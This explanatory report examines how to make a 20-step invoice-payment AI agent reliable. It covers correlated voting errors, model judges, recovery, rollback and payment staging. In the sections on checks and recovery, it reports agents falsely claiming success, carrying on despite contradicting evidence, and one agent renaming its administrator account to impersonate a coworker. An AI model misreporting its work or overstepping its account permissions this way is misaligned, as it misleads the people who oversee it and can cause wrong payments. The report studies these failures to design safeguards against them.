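Statisticians express the loss from correlation as an effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent votes that would carry as much information. It is the number of votes divided by the design effect from the tests of clustered invoices. For n votes with an average correlation of ρ between their errors, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, therefore, no number of votes is worth more than ten independent ones.

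| Votes | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 votes | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 8 attempts at a mathematics problem | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 30 estimates from different models | 0.591 | 1.65 |
| 30 estimates from one model | 0.906 | 1.10 |

The mathematics example comes from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026). The last two rows are from Fortuna and Bertalanič, who averaged numerical estimates instead of counting votes. Their models were small, so the correlations may not hold for stronger ones.

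The effective number describes how much the share of right votes varies, but it can be misleading about how often the majority is wrong. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it in a formula based on the normal distribution, which is reasonably accurate when errors are common. For three independent copies that each err once in 1,000 times, the formula gives a majority error rate of practically zero, while the exact rate is 3 per million. The invoice company needs a measure that works for rare errors.

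### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that the majority of them produce.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. According to Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version went through a million automated tests. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

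Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the problem they had chosen, and recommended that engineers use the method with care and include dependent errors in their calculations. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two responded that critics had misrepresented their work.

Programs can fail together even if their programmers never speak to each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Copies of one language model share their training and usually their instructions, so there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

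N-version programming went out of fashion outside safety-critical work largely because each additional version cost as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and people have begun to experiment with many versions again. However, the lower cost does not make the versions' failures more independent.

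### Three votes in the invoice process

Safety engineers often describe shared failures with a single number, the common-cause fraction β. It is the share of a component's failures that strike all its redundant copies at once. The remaining failures are independent. If a copy of the agent errs with probability q, a majority of three is wrong with probability of about

βq + 3((1 − β)q)²

With q = 1 in 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on β:

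| Share of errors common to all copies | Errors per million at each step | Compared with the limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | within it |
| 0.2% | 5.0 | at the limit |
| 1% | 12.9 | 2.6 times |
| 5% | 52.7 | 10.5 times |
| 20% | 202 | 40 times |

If 5% of errors are shared, the company has roughly one failure a day, about ten times its target of one in ten days. It meets the target only if fewer than about 1 error in 500 is shared. The effective number of votes is a poor indicator of this problem. With 5% of errors shared, three votes are still worth 2.7 independent ones, but the majority is wrong almost 18 times as often as with three independent votes.

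More votes reduce only the second term of the formula. With q = 1 in 1,000, the company needs β below 0.5% no matter how many votes it uses. In general, voting can't reduce the error rate by more than a factor of 1/β. If 5% of errors are shared, the limit is a factor of 20, so a single copy must be right 99.99% of the time for the vote to meet the target.

Acting only when all three copies agree doesn't remove the shared errors either. If the copies err independently, all three make the same mistake at most once in a billion times. But an error that all the copies share passes a unanimous vote as easily as a majority vote. The copies would also disagree somewhere on about 6% of invoices, or 60 a day, which the company would have to handle another way. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows how to choose between such rules when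 a wrong approval and a wrong rejection have different costs. In its model, fitted to votes from 28 language models on four tasks, some errors remain however large the committee is.

The company would struggle to show that β is below 0.2%. By the rule of three, it would need to observe about 1,500 errors by one copy, none of them repeated by the other copies. At 20 errors a day across all the steps, this would take 75 days, and the calculation assumes that β is the same for every step. The company could instead test the complete process, including the votes, on 30,000 invoices, which would take 30 days and require no estimate of β.

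A majority vote of three would probably fail that test even if all errors were independent. With 3 errors per million at each step, the company should expect 1.8 failures in 30,000 runs, and the chance of none is 17%. MAKER's rule with a lead of three would eliminate nearly all independent errors. Any failures in the test would then come from shared errors, and the accountant could look for their causes.

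### Making the copies err differently

The simplest way to vary the answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that this spread the estimates out much more but changed the group's error by at most about 1%. The error barely changes because the more random answers still scatter around the same mistaken estimate.

Letting the copies discuss the question did not remove the mistake either. Teams of five saw each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds. The spread of their estimates shrank by 93%, but their shared error did not change. Copies that reviewed only their own previous answers improved at least as much. Discussion could even harm the invoice company, because it would remove disagreement that might have revealed a problem.

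Varying the prompt between attempts has had mixed results. *Model Capability Dominates* assigned different strategies to different attempts at competition mathematics, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but this did not help. Choosing a more capable model mattered much more. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a team a different way to break down the question, and the error fell by 4.6%. The improvement was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods they tried.

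Combining different models helped more. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average for teams that each used only one of the models. But none of their 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model. The members' accuracy explained almost all the differences between mixtures, and the correlation between their errors explained very little. A company should therefore not add a much weaker model just for variety.

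Related models can also dominate a vote. If five of seven voters belong to one family and share an error, they outvote the other two. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes that each family settle on one answer before the families vote. This can help when families differ in size and each is right more often than not. It has no advantage when all the families are the same size.

For the same reason, replacing only one of the invoice company's three copies would achieve little. The other two would still outvote the replacement whenever they shared an error. All three voters have to differ, and the most promising differences are in the information they use and how they process it. Many suppliers can send a data file along with the PDF. One model could read the PDF, an ordinary program could extract the amount from the data file, and another model could work out the amount from the purchase order and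 delivery record. A blurred scan would then affect only one of the three.

An ordinary program doesn't misread documents the way a model does, but both can make the same error if they rely on the same source. If the supplier's clerk types the wrong account number, the mistake appears in both the PDF and the data file. A fraudster who sends a false invoice will make sure that the two match. For bank details, the company therefore needs at least one voter that doesn't rely on the invoice, such as a program that looks up the account in the supplier's existing record.

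## Catching and undoing errors without a person

An agent's error does no harm if something catches and corrects it before it takes effect. The invoice company's agent gets each of the 20 steps wrong once in 1,000 times, and the company can tolerate 5 errors per million at each step. Instead of relying on votes, it could check the result of every step. The share of errors that a check lets through is its *miss rate*, and here it can be at most 0.5%:

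1/1,000 × 0.5% = 5 per million

The company has to measure the miss rate on the agent's own errors, because overall accuracy can hide a high miss rate. If the agent gets one result in 1,000 wrong, a check that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but misses every error. A check could also catch every error by blocking every payment, so the company needs to know the false-alarm rate too, which is the share of correct results that the check rejects.

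### What different checks can catch

| Kind of check | Example | An error it can catch | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule or test | Check digits in the account number | A mistyped digit | The valid account of another company |
| Comparison with the outside world | Account in the supplier's record | An account number on a forged invoice | A supplier's record that is itself wrong |
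| Second model as judge | A model that reads the invoice and the proposed payment | An implausible ledger account | An ambiguous date that both models misread |
| The agent's own decision to stop | The agent reports that it can't read a scan | A guess at a blurred amount | A mistake the agent doesn't suspect |

Exact rules work best when they inspect the result itself. *OpenComputer* (2026) presents a set of test tasks for agents that operate desktop software. People judged 120 completed tasks, and a hard-coded check of the application's state agreed with them on 113. A model judge agreed on 95 because, according to the paper, it saw only part of what had happened and had to infer the rest.

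Language models don't yet write the rules for these checks reliably. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing checking programs for 222 agent tasks, using 4,993 hidden test cases. When all the models used the same software, GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but its programs accepted 5.4% of the invalid solutions and rejected about a third of the valid ones. In the records that the researchers analysed in detail, at least 88% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task.

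In one banking task, Astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless database query, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. Astra had never confirmed that a complete valid solution would pass. An invoice company should therefore test its rules on correct invoices as well as wrong ones.

Published checking programs had faults too. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because the original checks were defective. For 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. A company with the same fault in its software would release payments whose checks had been skipped.

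Checking an agent's work against the outside world catches errors even when the log looks orderly. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs in which a customer-service agent claimed success although the database showed none. Such false claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect and change things, the share was 3%. This suggests that independent access to the facts helps, but only the telecom tasks offered it, and they may have differed in other ways.

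The comparison must use a source that the error hasn't already affected. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luca Zanolini of models that approve payments. Every reliable way to fool the models involved a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

### How often model judges are wrong

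The best published miss rates for model judges are close to what the invoice company needs, but these judges reject a lot of correct work. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared three judges with people who had watched agents carry out tasks on websites. Their own judge, the Universal Verifier, uses GPT-5.2. It writes its criteria from the task before it examines the run, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a much simpler check at the end of simulated retail tasks.

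| Judge | Failed runs it approved | Correct runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, first set of runs | 1% | 32% |
| Universal Verifier, second set | 8% | 31% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini, first set | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini, second set | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, first set | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, second set | 60% | 12% |
| End-of-run check in retail tasks | 39% | 17% |

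A newer model alone did not solve the problem. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2 as well, its miss rate on the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 24% to 44%.

The 1% figure is also uncertain. The published accuracy and error rates imply that the first set contained only about 60 failed runs. By the rule of three, even a judge that caught all of them could have a true miss rate of 5%. The human labels contain errors too. After people read the judge's reasoning on the second set, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure.

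The retail check used the same model that had done the task, read at most the last eight messages and couldn't query the database. Despite these limits, it caught 83 of 137 failures and cost less than a cent per run. That would make it worthwhile in many processes, but not in one that needs a miss rate of 0.5%.

Agents' confident language may explain part of the difficulty. Advani found that judges rated a run as more complete when the agent's closing message claimed success, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge rated the false one more suspicious about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple statistical program based on words and word pairs did so about 83% of the time. It did worse when moved between airline and retail tasks, so a company would have to train it on its own runs. The judges, which included GPT-4o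 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available.

Advani also reports that the statistical program found 72% of false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. This exaggerates the difference, because the other published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test runs but only about 7% of the program's. Even a perfect judge could have found only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of its runs.

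### What false alarms cost

If the company's judge rejected 31% of correct invoices, it would stop about 300 correct invoices a day to find about 20 with errors. Checking every step makes this worse, because each invoice then has 20 chances of a false alarm. If false alarms were independent and occurred at only 1% of steps, the checks would still stop 18% of correct invoices at least once.

The agent could simply redo any rejected step until the result passed. Apart from the extra computation, this slightly raises the error rate, because the check keeps discarding correct results while the errors it misses get through. With an error rate of e, a miss rate of m and a false-alarm rate of a, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

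em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − a))

For e = 1 in 1,000, m = 0.5% and a = 31%, the formula gives 7.3 errors per million instead of 5. It assumes that every attempt is independent. If the judge always rejects a particular correct result, the agent will either repeat the step forever or eventually replace that result with a wrong one that passes.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Since a miss rate of 0.5% is hard to reach, the company might combine two checkers that each miss 5%. If they miss errors independently, both miss the same error 0.25% of the time, which leaves 2.5 errors per million. In general, Wang and colleagues note, the chance that both miss an error is

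P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The company can therefore meet its limit only if the second checker misses at most 10% of the errors that get past the first. The second checker ordinarily misses 5% of errors, but it could miss more than 10% of these because they may be harder to recognise.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have the same problem when one operator checks another's work. In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann defined five levels of dependence between two people's errors. For moderate dependence, if the second person normally errs with probability p, the probability after the first person has erred is

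(1 + 6p) / 7

With p = 5%, this is 18.6%, so the two checkers together miss 0.93% of errors.

| Dependence | Second checker misses what the first missed | Both miss | Errors per million at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Low | 9.75% | 0.49% | 4.9 |
| Moderate | 18.6% | 0.93% | 9.3 |
| High | 52.5% | 2.6% | 26 |
| Complete | 100% | 5% | 50 |

Only the first two levels meet the limit of 5. Swain and Guttmann wrote these formulas for people, and an analyst chooses the level by judgement, so the company can't use the table to determine which level applies to its checkers.

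Measurements suggest that the errors of model judges are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected for less than one item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Models that share errors can therefore be expected to miss those errors when they check each other's work.

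*Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* proposes comparing models earlier. The software accepts each short piece of text the agents write only if several different models support it. Otherwise, it discards the text and divides the task further. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over existing systems, but it can't remove an error that all the models share.

The company is more likely to catch errors if its checkers use different evidence. One could compare the account with the supplier's record while the other compares the amount with the purchase order, but then each catches only one kind of error. For both to catch a wrong account, the second must also check the account against a different source, such as the bank's service for matching an account number to its holder's name.

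To show that the second checker misses at most 10% of the errors that get past the first, the company would need to test it on about 30 of those errors, and it would have to catch every one. The agent makes about 20 errors a day across all the steps, and the first checker misses one of them, so the test would take a month. An accountant would have to inspect every invoice during that month to find the errors.

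### How recovery affects long runs

An error that gets past the check at one step may still come to light at a later one. Wang and colleagues describe this with a model of three states. A run is clean if it contains no error, contaminated if it contains an error that the agent can still correct, and failed if the damage is permanent. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q
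- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r
- a contaminated run fails with probability b

Unlike in Miranda's recovery model, a failed run can't come back. If the run is long enough, an error ends in failure with probability b/(r + b). Wang and colleagues chose q = 3% and b = 5% for illustration and varied r:

| Recovery probability r | Errors that end in failure | Runs not failed after 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
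|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 82% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 86% | 31% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 17% | 92% | 64% | 10% |
| 50% | 9% | 95% | 77% | 27% |

Raising r from 0 to 25% saves about one run in ten over 20 steps and makes survival almost six times as likely over 100 steps. Many of the runs that survive at r = 0 are contaminated, and only 4.8% of all runs are clean after 100 steps, compared with 58% at r = 25%.

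Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on recovery, which is true when q and b stay fixed. But the risk of failure at each step is roughly q × b/(r + b), so q and b matter as well. If errors were one-sixth as common (q = 0.5%) and the agent never recovered, 67% of runs would survive 100 steps, slightly more than with r = 25% and the original error rate. Recovery is important in practice because a company can add checks to a model whose error rate it can't change.

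A company can also lower b by postponing irreversible actions. With r = 25%, reducing b from 5% to 1% raises survival after 100 steps from 64% to 90%.

The invoice company can tolerate at most 1 error in 200 ending in failure. Under this model, the agent would have to be about 200 times as likely to correct an error at any given step (r) as to make it permanent (b).

### Why 95 failed runs did not recover

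Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and their findings suggest why r may be low. The errors typically occurred early, which left plenty of time to correct them, and 68 of the runs contained evidence against the error before the failure.

In 41 of these 68 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

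Detecting a problem did not help much either. Agents responded to a sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the wrong information completely, and only four removed part of it. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the information that had caused the trouble. If an invoice agent has stored the wrong supplier, a new search for the purchase order will fail for the same reason as the last one.

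These results are tentative because no person has yet checked a sample of the language model's annotations. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and the model's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of them. This comparison is imperfect because the model looked for the earliest error, while the people looked for the one whose correction would have saved the run.

The study included only failed runs, and an agent that corrected its error would probably have succeeded and been left out. The study therefore shows what unsuccessful recovery looks like, but not how often recovery succeeds.

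The annotating model also labelled each run with the controls that could have caught the error. These included an independent judge that read the neglected evidence (74% of runs), a fixed statement of the task and its limits (67%), and checking a belief against the outside world before acting on it (43%). Nobody has rerun the agents with these controls, so the percentages are only estimates of what might work.

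### Why rollback cannot bring back a payment

Many agent systems save checkpoints, copies of the agent's state that the software can restore after an error. In the study of failed runs, the annotating model classified restoring a checkpoint as sufficient in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the error was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

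A checkpoint also covers only what the software controls. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the renamed account in place.

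Payments are even harder to undo, because the money leaves the company. If the software restores a checkpoint from before a transfer, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a study of five agent frameworks in which researchers demonstrated such a double payment.

The same thing can happen without a checkpoint if the bank carries out a transfer but its confirmation gets lost, because the agent can't tell whether the transfer happened. In UndoBench, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, LIMBO, leading models repeated an action that was already under way, or acted twice on a request that had arrived twice, in 56–74% of episodes.

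Software engineers prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In LIMBO, adding a key to every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. A key calculated from the text of the request may not work with a language model, which can word the same request differently the second time. The invoice company could avoid this by assigning a key when the invoice arrives, before the agent reads it.

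### Staging, limits and delays

The safest arrangement is to let the agent prepare payments and queue them, but not release them. Ordinary software releases the queue once a day, after the checks have run. If a payment fails a check, the software deletes it from the queue, so nobody has to ask for the money back. Cordon, a research system that Wang and colleagues describe, works this way, holding back all of an agent's outgoing actions and examining them together before it releases any.

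The timing of a check matters. Zhang and colleagues tested a retail check that ran after the agent had finished, so a rejection could leave a refund or cancellation in place. Even a judge that caught every error would have had this problem.

A queue also lets software check payments as a group. It can look for two payments with the same amount and supplier, or for an unusual number of changed bank accounts. In the earlier example, a software update sends 500 payments of €2,000 each to wrong accounts in one day, and the company loses €1 million. If the software checking the queue stopped releasing payments after the tenth changed account of the day, the company would lose at most €20,000.

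A delay helps only if the error can be caught before the delay ends. When a supplier's bank account changes, the software could hold the payment for three days and send a notice to the contact address already on file. The real supplier could then object to a change it never requested. The company would pay some invoices late and might lose discounts for early payment.

The software must also release exactly the payment it checked. If the agent can edit the queue after the check, an approved payment of €1,580 can go out as €1,850. Once the money has gone, the company can only compensate for the error, for example by asking the supplier for a refund, and that request can fail. A message that revealed confidential prices can't be taken back.

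### Does the agent know when to stop?

An agent can also prevent an error by declining to act, which researchers call abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most benchmarks discourage abstention because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores better than one that admits uncertainty.

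Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

The invoice company can calculate its own threshold. If handing an invoice to a clerk costs €10 and a wrong payment costs €2,000, the agent should stop whenever the chance of a wrong payment exceeds 10/2,000, or 0.5%. This works only if the agent can tell a 0.5% risk from a 0.05% risk. Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in how well models' stated confidence separates successes from failures.

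Other recent evidence is mixed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a 2024 preprint in which models that lacked a required value tended to invent one instead of asking. In Advani's newer data, GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, although the Qwen model reasons at length before it answers. It often explained why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

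Agents notice obvious errors more often than subtle ones. In a 2026 experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers deliberately made tools fail. Agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. For an invoice agent, a clear scan with the wrong account number is more dangerous than an unreadable scan, which would probably make the agent stop.

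### The work that returns to people

Every time the agent stops, someone has to finish the invoice. If it stops on 5% of invoices and a clerk needs 15 minutes for each, the company needs 12.5 hours of clerks' time a day. That is far less than the 250 hours needed for all 1,000 invoices, but stopping is worthwhile only if the agent stops on the ones with errors. About 20 invoices a day contain an error. If the agent picked its 50 invoices at random, it would catch one of these on average, but it has to catch 99.5% of them to meet the company's target.

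Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. Wang and colleagues cite a study called READY, in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of about 100 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The invoice process, with 20 steps and no review, would go well beyond what most of these systems do.

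Human reviewers also miss errors. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular change. If the company sends its doubtful invoices to a clerk, it also has to measure how often the clerk misses errors.
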